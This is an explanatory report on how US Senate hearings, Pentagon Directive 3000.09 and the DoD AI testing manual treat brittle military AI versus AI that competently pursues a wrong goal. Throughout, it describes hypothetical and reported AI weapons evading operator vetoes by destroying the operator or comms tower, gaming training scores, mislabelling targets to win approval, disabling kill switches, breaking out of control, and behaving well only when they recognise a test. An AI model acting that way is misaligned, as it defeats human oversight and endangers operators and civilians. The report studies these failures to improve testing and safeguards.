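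Selva's safeguard, a human decision before any killing, could help with either failure. A person can refuse a strike after seeing that a program has mistaken a school bus for an army lorry. A person can also refuse a strike that serves the wrong goal, provided that the machine cannot fire without permission. In Hamilton's story, a human made the final decision and the drone attacked anyway, so the rule needs a physical or software lock to enforce it. The rule also does not help with systems that only advise, such as Version B, the reconnaissance drone that misled its commander by counting one launcher 60 times.

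Selva also discussed brittleness in his answer, but as an opportunity. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the United States should study autonomous weapons partly to find their vulnerabilities and exploit them to defend itself.

### Brittle models and a question about goals

By 2023 brittleness had become a common theme. All three witnesses used the word or a form of it at the *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held on 19 April, five weeks before Hamilton's talk. The witnesses were Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir; and Josh Lospinoso, chief executive of Shift5, which works on the cybersecurity of weapon systems.

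Sankar gave the plainest description of brittleness, calling it "the failure condition" of AI models. In their "sweet spot" they seem more than human, he said, but slightly outside it they become "moronic". He wanted regulation to focus on red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, so that users would learn where a model works and where it behaves unexpectedly. He also expected developers to keep testing as they upgraded their models. These measures suit brittleness, but it was the only failure condition he described, and it does not cover systems that go wrong through excessive competence.

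Sankar also advised the Pentagon more broadly to "field to learn", meaning to give AI to users as early as possible and improve it with their feedback. This is a reasonable way to find brittleness if the early uses are low-risk, because soldiers will notice that a recognition program fails in snow. It works less well for finding a wrong goal, because users may be satisfied with the results. The commander who received version B's 60 sightings had no reason to complain, and positive feedback would have reinforced the circling.

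Lospinoso concentrated on attacks by enemies. He warned of data poisoning, in which someone alters a model's training data, and of adversarial attacks, such as putting a few dots on a stop sign so that a self-driving car mistakes it for a green light. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that engineers should fix such weaknesses before deploying AI widely, instead of adding security afterwards as they had with the internet. That safeguard suits the attacks he described, but poisoning could also give a system a wrong goal, which would need a separate check.

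Matheny was mainly concerned about theft and misuse. He feared that people would develop cyberweapons and biological weapons using stolen American AI models or models that depended on American chips. He proposed a licensing system, stronger cybersecurity at AI companies and export controls on chips. In his written statement, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he adds that companies should report large computing clusters, training runs and models. He suggests thresholds of more than 1,000 AI chips and more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. These measures are suited to addressing misuse. He also calls for research into general methods of evaluating the safety of AI systems before deployment. Such methods could cover wrong goals, but he does not specify which failures they should cover.

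Matheny thought other countries' models were "very brittle" and wanted the government to fund research on how to break them with adversarial attacks and data poisoning. Lospinoso made a similar suggestion about subverting enemy AI. Armed forces must guard against brittleness in their own AI but can also exploit it in an enemy's, which may help explain why it came up so readily.

Senators also sometimes spoke about misuse by people rather than AI pursuing the wrong goal. Senator Joe Manchin, who chaired the session, opened by saying that defence applications needed safeguards against "misuse or unintended use". Both terms describe what people do with an application, not AI doing something unintended. He later asked how to keep the companies' products out of "nefarious situations", which is also a worry about users.

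The session came closest to the question of goals at the end, when Senator Mike Rounds, a pilot, contrasted AI with an autopilot, which flies to a point that the pilot has programmed. It seemed to him that AI would also decide how to get there and "where it wants to go". He asked the witnesses to criticise this picture. Sankar replied that it was right in the limiting case, but that current models were "tools, not agents" and so brittle that people would have to act as editors. Lospinoso hoped that pilots would stay in aircraft for a considerable time, given "the brittleness of these models". Matheny called the systems co-pilots in training that still needed a lot of supervision.

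These answers were sensible for the models of April 2023, but they did not address what Rounds had described. If an aircraft chooses its own destination, making it less brittle helps it get there even when the destination is wrong. Sankar came closest to addressing this when he distinguished tools from agents and added that the tools could become agents, because a wrong goal is more dangerous when a system can act on it. Lospinoso gave the session's clearest example of conflating brittleness with wrong goals, because he treated reliability as the condition for letting a machine decide where to go.

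### Cheating on tests and breaking out of the box

The cybersecurity subcommittee returned to AI on 25 March 2025, with Rounds now in the chair. The official record of the hearing is the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025). One witness, RAND vice president Jim Mitre, discussed AI beyond human control as a separate problem. He listed five national security problems that might come from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level or greater ability across a wide range of mental tasks: a sudden decisive weapon, a shift in the balance of power, instability caused by an international race, misuse by amateurs who want help building dangerous weapons, and an AI that becomes "an independent actor on the global stage".

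Mitre's example of an independent actor was an AI with advanced programming skills that could "break out of the box" and operate across computer networks. In this example, people lose control of a very capable system, which need not be confused or in unfamiliar conditions. He later discussed AI in weapon systems that might act "in ways that are inconsistent with human intentions". He asked whether the Pentagon needed kill switches and whether it could cut a model off from certain applications. He also wanted the government to plan ahead for a loss of control.

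These safeguards fit the danger well, though they limit the damage without correcting the goal. A kill switch would stop both a drone lost in fog and one hunting its operator. But a capable system with a wrong goal may gain by disabling the switch, just as the drone in Hamilton's story gained by destroying the communication tower. Engineers would need to put the switch out of the system's reach and test whether the system tries to interfere with it.

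Dan Tadross, head of public sector business at the AI company Scale AI, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that most large language models "essentially cheat" on existing benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. He said they score abnormally high because they have already seen the tests. This problem is closer to brittleness than to pursuing a wrong goal, though the word "cheat" suggests a goal. Even if a high score is not its goal, a model can repeat answers from its training data and then do worse on a new question.

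Scale AI's remedy was to build custom tests on military subjects and keep them out of the training data. Such tests should show how a model handles unfamiliar questions, but they may not reveal a wrong goal, because a model can recognise that it is being tested even when the questions are new to it. David Ferris, who led public sector work at the AI company Cohere, agreed that developers could game public benchmarks and that high scores were often a poor guide to performance in real conditions. He recommended combining custom tests with human evaluation. Human evaluators might catch a model that reaches correct answers by unwelcome means, but only if they examine more than the answers.

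Tadross also said that the Pentagon would need a shared data system to deal with distribution shift, so that it could retrain and retest models when their environment changed significantly. That would help version A in smoke but would leave version B's faulty score in place.

The senators pressed the witnesses on how closely people should supervise these systems. Rounds distinguished a human "in the loop", who makes the decision, from one "on the loop", who arms a system and lets it act, and one over the loop, who is not involved at all. Tadross replied that keeping a human in the loop slows the system down. Close-in defensive guns on ships already fire automatically when certain triggers occur, he said, because events move too fast for a person. He thought AI would need thorough evaluation before taking on a similar role.

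Senator Jacky Rosen then said that if AI makes the choice, there are still people on the ground whom the computer "may or may not really care too much about". Her objection was, in everyday language, about what the system values, and better evaluation of accuracy would not answer it. She said she did not expect an answer, and the discussion moved on to how much electricity data centres use.

### Whether people can keep up

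The 2026 hearings put more weight on speed. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 30 April that "we absolutely have to stay ahead". His remark implies that the danger is losing a race, which would call for faster adoption. It has no bearing on whether a system is brittle or has the wrong goal. Lee also reports that some Democratic lawmakers thought the military was ignoring critical guardrails.

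Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, shared Democrats' doubts about pace. On 19 May she chaired a subcommittee hearing whose witnesses included research officials from the Navy and the Air Force (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes her on the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organisation that develops and fields uncrewed systems. Its budget request had risen from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. At the same time, she said, the Pentagon was joining AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate". Her concern that the rules had fallen behind the technology would apply both to brittle AI and to AI that competently pursues the wrong goal.

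Critics at a hearing in Washington on 16 September made the more specific complaint that people will not be able to check targets as quickly as AI proposes them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This weakens the safeguard that Selva had relied on. An operator on an eight-hour shift can give ten minutes to each of 48 proposed targets but only 30 seconds to each of 960. In 30 seconds the operator might still notice that a picture shows a bus, but to discover that a program has been favouring the wrong sort of target, they would have to compare many proposals, which someone approving them one at a time is unlikely to do.

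### The failures and safeguards side by side

The table compares the seven witnesses whose testimony describes both a failure and a safeguard. It leaves out Hegseth and Ernst, whose quoted remarks were about pace.

| Witness | Failure described | Safeguard proposed | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selva, 2017 | Robots that people cannot control, with no cause given | A human decides whether to kill | Partly: the machine must be unable to fire without that decision |
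| Matheny, 2023 | Theft and misuse of American AI | Licensing, reporting, cybersecurity, export controls | Yes, for misuse |
| Sankar, 2023 | Brittleness | Red teaming and continuous testing | Yes |
| Lospinoso, 2023 | Poisoned data and adversarial attacks | Fixing weaknesses before wide deployment | Yes, for brittleness; a poisoned goal needs its own check |
| Mitre, 2025 | AI that acts against human intentions or escapes control | Kill switches, cutting off access, contingency plans | Mostly: they contain the system but leave its goal unchanged |
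| Tadross, 2025 | Inflated test scores and changed conditions | Unseen tests and retraining | Yes, for brittleness |
| Ferris, 2025 | Public tests that poorly predict real performance | Custom tests and human evaluation | Yes, for brittleness |

Most of these witnesses chose a sensible remedy for the failure they had in mind. Mitre distinguished uncontrolled AI from misuse and proposed separate safeguards for it. Sankar and Tadross recommended testing and retraining for brittleness, and didn't claim that these would fix anything else. The larger gap is that nobody in these exchanges proposed a test specifically to find a wrong goal before a system enters service.

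Testimony from seven witnesses at three hearings is not a representative sample of what Congress has heard. All seven appeared before the same Senate committee, six of them before its cybersecurity subcommittee, where questions about attacks and theft are to be expected. Selva was the only serving defence official. Two of the others came from RAND, and four worked for companies with products to sell to the Pentagon.

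## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this means that people decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they need not control it by hand. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor uses the phrase "human in the loop", as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. It contains no rule that keeps a human operator in every lethal decision, although Senator Peters described it that way to General Selva. A Pentagon official also said in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop",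 according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed the Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in November 2012. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Scharre (2023), who had helped draft the original, treated the revision in *NOTEWORTHY* as the first major update since then. The broad approach stayed the same, but some small wording changes affect which failures the directive covers.

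A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon appears not to have published one by early December. It may have finished a new text without releasing it, although the law requires the defence secretary to tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days. The 2023 text is therefore the latest that outsiders can read. The Pentagon is also preparing a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). New international rules are unlikely soon. In November the United States looked set to oppose negotiations on a binding agreement, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*.

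### What counts as a failure

The directive's stated purpose is to reduce the frequency and harm of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further help from an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The 2012 definition applied only if the force resulted in damage, but the 2023 definition dropped that condition, so a missile that narrowly misses a friendly aircraft now counts. The definition applies whatever the cause, so a drone that bombs a school bus because insurgents painted the bus's roof has carried out an unintended engagement, and so has one that kills its operator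 to prevent a veto.

The directive's definition of failure fits brittleness better than it fits competent pursuit of the wrong goal. A failure is a loss of intended functionality or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The directive lists as causes human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing (sending false signals), decoys, other enemy actions, and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text repeated the old list. The list omits badly chosen or badly learned objectives. It is explicitly incomplete, so a reviewer could add them, but an engineer who used it as a checklist would not be prompted to look for them.

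The general wording also doesn't clearly cover AI that competently pursues the wrong goal. The drone in Colonel Hamilton's story does what its designers rewarded, so it arguably performs as designed but not as intended. "Inability" is a poor description of the CoinRun agent, which could reach the coin but ran past it.

Some wrong goals would not produce an unintended engagement. Suppose a commander gives an armed drone 12 missiles and permission to attack any enemy vehicle in a valley, expecting it to destroy missile launchers first. Its developers awarded one point per vehicle, whatever the type, so it destroys 12 supply trucks, which are easier to hit. Every launcher survives, but a tester counting unintended engagements would record none, because each truck was a permitted target. The 2023 text adds that a weapon must keep unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission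 objectives", which gives the tester some basis for objecting. The Pentagon added this requirement to make clear that it did not want weapons that were safe only because they never fired.

### What testing must show

Both texts require rigorous testing, along with training and tactics for the people who use the weapon. Together these measures should produce three results.

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
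|---|---|---|
| How certain the results are | The measures "will ensure" them | The measures "will provide sufficient confidence" in them |
| Performance against an enemy | The weapon functions as anticipated against adaptive adversaries | The same, against adversaries taking "realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| Commanders' and operators' intentions | It finishes within the intended time, or else stops or asks an operator | It also keeps to the intended area and other constraints, or else stops or asks |
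| Robustness | It is robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements or "loss of control" to unauthorised parties | It is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures |

The requirements on enemies and robustness mainly address brittleness. The word "adaptive" matters because a test against a fixed set of decoys would show only that a weapon can handle those decoys. In the Go experiments, programs that had learned to resist known attacks still often lost to newly trained attackers. Under the 2023 wording, testers can leave out far-fetched countermeasures, which is sensible if they correctly judge what an enemy could do.

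"Sufficient confidence" is a more honest promise than "ensure", because testing cannot rule out failure. A weapon with a 1 percent failure rate would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, chance of completing 300 independent trials without an unintended engagement. If a weapon does complete them, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 1 percent, but only in conditions like those of the trials. They learn little about how the weapon performs in smoke if every trial took place in clear weather, and nothing about how it responds to a refusal if the operator approved every strike. Another 3,000 trials with no refusals would not fill that second gap. The change of wording was incomplete, because the 2023 section on testing still begins with measures "to ensure" the same results.

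The 2023 text added requirements for AI. Developers must make it resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks, and testers must confirm that it is "robust according to design requirements". The armed services must also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing. These are good safeguards against brittleness, but checking a system against its design requirements cannot reveal that the requirements were wrong.

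### Clauses that could catch a wrong goal

Neither text mentions the objective that a system learns in training, but parts of both could lead testers to it. The most promising is a requirement to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". The 2012 text limited this to behaviour caused by the effects of complex environments on the weapon. The 2023 text dropped that limit, so the requirement can now cover behaviour learned in training, such as circling a launcher for points. Neither text explains how to carry out the analysis.

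For weapons that need senior approval, the 2023 text also requires officials to verify that the design accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. It lists the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" as one example of what to examine, and an official could use this to ask what the developers rewarded in training. These weapons must also be quick to reprogram if they show unintended behaviour. A more general clause requires testing that the algorithms in any weapon with AI can be reprogrammed "on new input data", although new data alone would not correct a faulty score used in training.

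Other changes made the directive less useful against AI that pursues the wrong goal. The 2012 text referred repeatedly to "loss of control of the system", often without adding "to unauthorized parties". It probably meant hijacking throughout, but a reader could have applied the shorter phrase to a weapon that nobody controlled. The 2023 text refers instead to unauthorised parties interfering with the weapon, which covers more kinds of hacking but is harder to apply to a system that escapes control by itself.

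The 2012 text also required that if an uncrewed vehicle carrying a semi-autonomous weapon lost communications, the weapon must not select and engage targets that an operator had not already chosen. This rule would have removed the drone's incentive to destroy the communication tower in Hamilton's story, provided that engineers enforced it with a lock the drone could not override. The 2023 text omits the rule. It still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets chosen by an operator, but this definition describes the designers' intent and does not specify what should happen when the signal fails.

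### The Patriot failures of 1991 and 2003

The history of the Patriot air defence system shows why a defence ministry would write rules like these, though the directive does not mention the system. A small timing error contributed to the deaths at Dhahran in 1991. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied by 0.1 to get seconds. Computers cannot store one tenth exactly in binary, and the Patriot's value was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours of continuous running, the computer had counted 3.6 million tenths, so the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds (3,600,000 × 0.000000095). A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for the incoming missile in the wrong place and the battery did not fire.

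The Patriot's designers expected it to move often and run for only a few hours at each site. The software worked in those conditions but failed when the Army used it differently, so it was brittle even though it used no machine learning. The Army had already written a fix, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery had poor communications with other units. The Patriot crew thought they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.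 A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

The Patriot had the right goal in each case, to stop incoming missiles, and better software would have made it safer. The directive lists many of the causes of these failures, including coding errors, degraded communications, faulty interaction between people and machines, and unanticipated situations. A list drawn from such experience will cover brittleness well, because weapons of that period did not learn their own goals. The Tornado case also shows that human approval offers limited protection when the person relies on the machine's description of the target.

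### Do commanders' intentions cover both failures?

A defender of the directive could argue that it needs no separate clause on wrong goals, because it already requires weapons to act consistently with commanders' and operators' intentions, whatever might cause them to stray. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, read the directive broadly in his June letter to Hegseth about the planned update, crediting it with ensuring that weapons "function as expected and intended" (Gallego, 2026). But he singled out brittleness as a cause of failure. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that enemies might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths.

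An official who wanted to stop a misaligned weapon could rely on the broad reading, but the clause itself is narrower. It concerns the time, place and other constraints within which a weapon completes an engagement. The drone that destroyed 12 supply trucks stayed in the valley and finished on time, so it complied with the clause unless the commander had made "launchers first" an explicit constraint.

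The instruction to stop or ask applies when a weapon is "unable" to stay within these limits, so someone or something has to detect that this has happened. A brittle system may not detect it. KataGo's estimates often gave no warning until just before it lost, so a rule to ask for help when in trouble would have taken effect too late. A system with a wrong goal may be able to stay within the limits and still not do so. Asking might even lower its score, as it would for Hamilton's drone if the operator was likely to refuse.

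When a weapon does request approval for a strike, the operator may have only the weapon's own report to judge by. Suppose the weapon is rewarded for each approved strike and has learned that operators approve 90 percent of strikes labelled "launcher" but only 20 percent of those labelled "truck". It can then earn more reward by labelling trucks as launchers. The operator would approve strikes that appear to match the commander's intentions, and the records would show that the weapon requested approval every time. Brittle software can also mislabel a target without any such incentive, as the Patriot did with the Tornado.

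The 2023 text partly addresses this by requiring "transparent feedback on system status" and data sources that relevant personnel can audit. It does not require a source of information independent of the weapon, such as a second drone with its own camera. An independent source would help with both failures because the operator could compare the label with the target.

### Senior review and waivers

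The directive requires ordinary testing for all the weapons it covers. Some autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

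The first review happens too early to show whether a system has learned the wrong goal, since developers may not have finished training it. At that stage, officials can check only that the design and test plans are sound. After approval, a weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Retraining it with a slightly different training score might alter its behaviour a great deal, but the directive does not make clear whether this would count as a substantial change to the algorithm.

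Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks, as long as they target equipment rather than people. The Patriot would probably be exempt on one of these grounds, whether it fired automatically or waited for its crew. The exemptions make sense for defences that must react in seconds, but that speed also makes it harder for an operator to correct a mistake.

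The deputy defence secretary can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Under the 2012 directive, the waiver did not cover the legal review that officials had to confirm. The 2023 version drops that exception, although it separately requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. The waiver does not cover the testing rules, so a weapon fielded urgently should still be tested. A law passed for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it grants a waiver, and the Senate is considering a bill that would write some of the directive's testing rules into law.

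Outsiders have little evidence of how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was quiet about them nine months after the revision, and in June 2026 DefenseScoop still described the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming". There is some evidence on whether AI in weapons meets a related requirement to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

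Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the coming update because he trusted the military to prioritise reliability. Armed forces have a strong reason to reject weapons that break down or miss, but less reason to reject a weapon that pursues the wrong goal, since it may look reliable on the measure the buyers have chosen.

### Software that recommends targets

Version B of the reconnaissance drone falls outside the directive because it is unarmed. Both texts exclude unarmed uncrewed vehicles, and the 2023 text also excludes any autonomous or semi-autonomous system that is not a weapon system. Software that analyses images at a headquarters and recommends targets usually falls outside the directive too, even if a commander acts on every recommendation.

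Whether the directive covers a piece of software depends on where it runs. The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that point out possible targets to an operator or rank selected targets by priority. A recognition program built into an armed drone therefore has to pass the directive's tests. The same program on a headquarters computer may not have to, although it could influence many more strikes. The directive takes its definition of a weapon system from a separate Pentagon dictionary, which leaves some room for argument. A lawyer might persuade officials that software closely linked to a launcher is part of the weapon.

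Gallego asked how the updated directive would guard against harm from AI targeting recommendations. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the term "autonomous weapon system" to software that commands weapons, on the grounds that the decision to strike is increasingly made there rather than in the drone or missile. This would cover programs that choose targets and order attacks by themselves. But the proposed definition still covers only software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it could exclude a program that only makes recommendations. CSIS also wants to cover any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which would include such programs if the Pentagon took it literally. The Pentagon would have to choose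 between these two standards when writing the new text.

Recommendations also make it harder to decide whether an engagement was unintended. Suppose headquarters software marks a farm as a launcher site, an officer selects it, and a missile hits it exactly. It is more reasonable to call the engagement unintended, because the officer meant to strike a launcher, but on a literal reading the officer intended to strike that building, so the engagement was intended. An investigator who considered it unintended would have to find out whether the software misread the image, relied on an old map or had learned to favour farms. The directive would not have required anyone to test the software for any of these faults.

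## The Pentagon's rules for testing AI

Headquarters software that recommends targets usually falls outside Directive 3000.09, but other Pentagon rules for testing AI can cover it. The most detailed are in *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024 and applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems whether or not they carry weapons. The manual deals with operational testing, in which military users try out a system in realistic conditions, and live fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do.

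The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, wrote the manual. In July 2026, *DoW Issuances*, an official list from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the defence department), still included the manual with its original date and no amendments, so it is probably still in force. It may soon change, since DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) announces plans to "reexamine and overhaul" testing policy and manuals.

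Each armed service's operational test agency plans and carries out the tests. The programme manager, who is in charge of developing and buying the system, must give these testers access to its training data and technical specifications. A wider test team must include AI experts. DOT&E reviews the plans for programmes on its oversight list, mainly large or important ones. Testing must keep pace with changes to the AI and continue after the system enters service. Many of the procedures come from a parent instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024). The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development.

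### Systems the manual excludes

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labelled with the right answer, because the testing procedures for it are the most mature. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or other advanced types of AI. DOT&E promises to update the manual once procedures for those types mature.

This exclusion matters more for wrong goals than for brittleness, because it leaves out the kinds of system in which researchers have most clearly shown AI competently pursuing a wrong goal. The CoinRun agent, Anthropic's Hacker-Opus and the flight control of version B (the invented drone that circles one launcher) all learned their goals through reinforcement learning, and language models such as Claude are generative AI.

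DOT&E had a reasonable motive, since testers who followed immature procedures might give commanders false confidence. The Pentagon's general testing rules still apply to the excluded systems, as does the directive if they are autonomous weapons. But this manual gives their testers no AI-specific procedures.

It is unclear how the manual applies to a system that combines both types, such as Version B, which uses supervised learning to recognise launchers and reinforcement learning to decide where to fly. The manual requires testers to examine AI models together with the rest of the system, which would favour testing the whole drone. But an official could also read the exclusion as permission to test only the recognition software. The manual is not entirely consistent either, because it tells testers to plan for "hallucinations", a problem of generative AI.

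### Realistic conditions and hostile attacks

The manual's best safeguard against brittleness is a set of test data that the developers never see. The set must share no examples with the training data, represent realistic operations, and include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. For version A, the drone that works poorly in smoke, testers could include smoky photographs, and the developers could not prepare the drone for those particular pictures.

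Testers also have to look at how performance varies across conditions. Suppose version A succeeds on 95 percent of photographs without smoke and 60 percent of those with smoke. If 10 percent of the test photographs show smoke, its overall score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60, or 91.5 percent. Reporting only that average would not be enough, because the manual requires evidence about the full range of conditions in which the military expects to use the system.

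One suggested measure, which checks whether the test data lacks combinations of features that occur in real operations, could also expose goal misgeneralization. Suppose the recognition software, like the truck-following drone, learned to look for the fuel trucks that stood beside launchers in training. It would do well on photographs that show both vehicles or neither, but fail on those that show only a launcher or only a truck. A test set with all four combinations would reveal the mistake. Choosing which features to vary is difficult, because just 20 features that can each be present or absent produce more than a million combinations.

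Live fire tests must include attempts to deceive the system, poison its data or extract information from it. These attacks mainly test for brittleness, although poisoned data could also give a system a wrong goal. Under the manual, testers should plan to re-evaluate their measures as threats change. The Go experiments suggest that they should look for new attacks as well as repeat old ones.

### What the testers count

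The basic measures are accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Precision is the share of reported launchers that are real, and recall is the share of real launchers that the system reports. Suppose neither drone mistakes anything else for a launcher, so both have a precision of 100 percent. In smoke, version A finds 12 of 20 launchers, a recall of 60 percent. Version B photographs one launcher 100 times and confirms it in 60 of the photographs, so its recall is also 60 percent if testers count photographs. If they count launchers, it has found 1 of 20, a recall of 5 percent.

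The same statistic can therefore reveal the wrong goal or conceal it. The Department of Defense requires test plans to tailor their measures to the mission, which should lead a careful tester to count launchers. The department also lets developers retrain a model until it reaches the required scores. Retraining is sensible if the scores reflect what commanders want, but otherwise it can strengthen the unwanted behaviour.

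Other requirements relate more closely to a system's goals. Testers should record how often a system performs unintended tasks and whether its users can predict, recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. They must also describe "emergent behavior", which the manual defines as unexpected behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed. This definition would cover a system circling a launcher. The manual improves on the directive, which does not define the term, but it does not explain how to search for such behaviour. One method it recommends is to compare the outputs of similar systems and treat disagreements as signs of a fault. This would fail if both systems had learned from the same bad score.

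### After a system enters service

The programme manager must decide in advance which changes will trigger new tests. Testers must help detect data drift, a change in the data that reaches the system. They must also support monitoring of the system in service, with tools such as automatic alerts and ways to disengage the system or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode.

An alarm for data drift would help with version A, because smoky photographs differ from its training data, but not with version B if the valley looked the same as the test range. Rolling version B back to earlier software would help only if that software had a better goal. A mode that let the operator choose the route would stop the circling.

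The following table sorts the manual's main requirements by the failure they address. The classification is not the manual's own.

| Requirement | Aimed at | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Test data that developers never see | Brittleness | A wrong goal may still earn a high score |
| Checks for missing combinations of features | Both | Testers have to choose the right features |
| Deception, poisoning and other attacks | Brittleness | A poisoned goal needs a separate check |
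| Accuracy, precision and recall | Brittleness | The result depends on what testers count |
| Records of unintended tasks and emergent behaviour | Both | The manual gives no method for finding them |
| Users' ability to predict and react | Both | Users may be content with misleading results |
| Detection of data drift | Brittleness | A wrong goal can do harm without any drift |
| Disengagement and safer modes | Both | They limit the damage but leave the fault |

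None of these requirements is aimed only at unintended goals. Some evidence also suggests that monitoring after fielding is patchy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional watchdog, asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs. Ten selected projects cannot show how common the problem is.

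### What 300 trials without a failure can prove

Even a well-designed test leaves some uncertainty about how often a system fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 percent confidence look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For small failure rates the answer is close to a simple rule:

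highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials

Testers need 300 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and about 30,000 to support a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000. If each trial is a flight and testers fly five a day, 300 trials take 60 days and 30,000 take more than 16 years. If one trial fails, testers need about 470 in total to support the 1 percent claim.

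Simulation is often the only practical way to run so many trials, but testers first have to check it against reality. In the 2025 fiscal year, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy because the programmes had too few resources for these checks. Recognition software is easier to test because it can process 30,000 photographs quickly. But 1,500 photographs of each of 20 launchers are not 30,000 independent trials, since a program that misses a launcher in one photograph will probably miss it in others.

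The calculation also depends on how testers define failure. If they pass every flight that confirms a launcher, version B could succeed 30,000 times in a row without looking for a second one. More trials would then increase the testers' confidence without better informing the commander.

### When a model recognises the test

The calculation also assumes that the system will behave in use as it did in the test. This may be false if the model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

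Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of 300 trials as tests and behaves well in those trials whatever it would do in real use. Only the other 60 trials are informative. If all 300 go well, the highest plausible failure rate in real use is about 5 percent rather than 1 percent, which means up to almost 500 failures in 10,000 uses rather than up to 100.

| Share of trials recognised | Informative trials | Highest plausible failure rate in use |
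|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1 percent |
| 50 percent | 150 | 2 percent |
| 80 percent | 60 | 5 percent |
| 95 percent | 15 | 18 percent |
| All | 0 | No limit |

Testers would need 1,500 trials to get 300 informative ones again if the model still recognised 80 percent of them as tests. Even the 5 percent figure may be too optimistic, because the unrecognised trials may not be typical. Testers work hardest on rare and dangerous situations, which may also look the most artificial. If the model recognises all of those, the 60 informative trials will mostly cover routine work.

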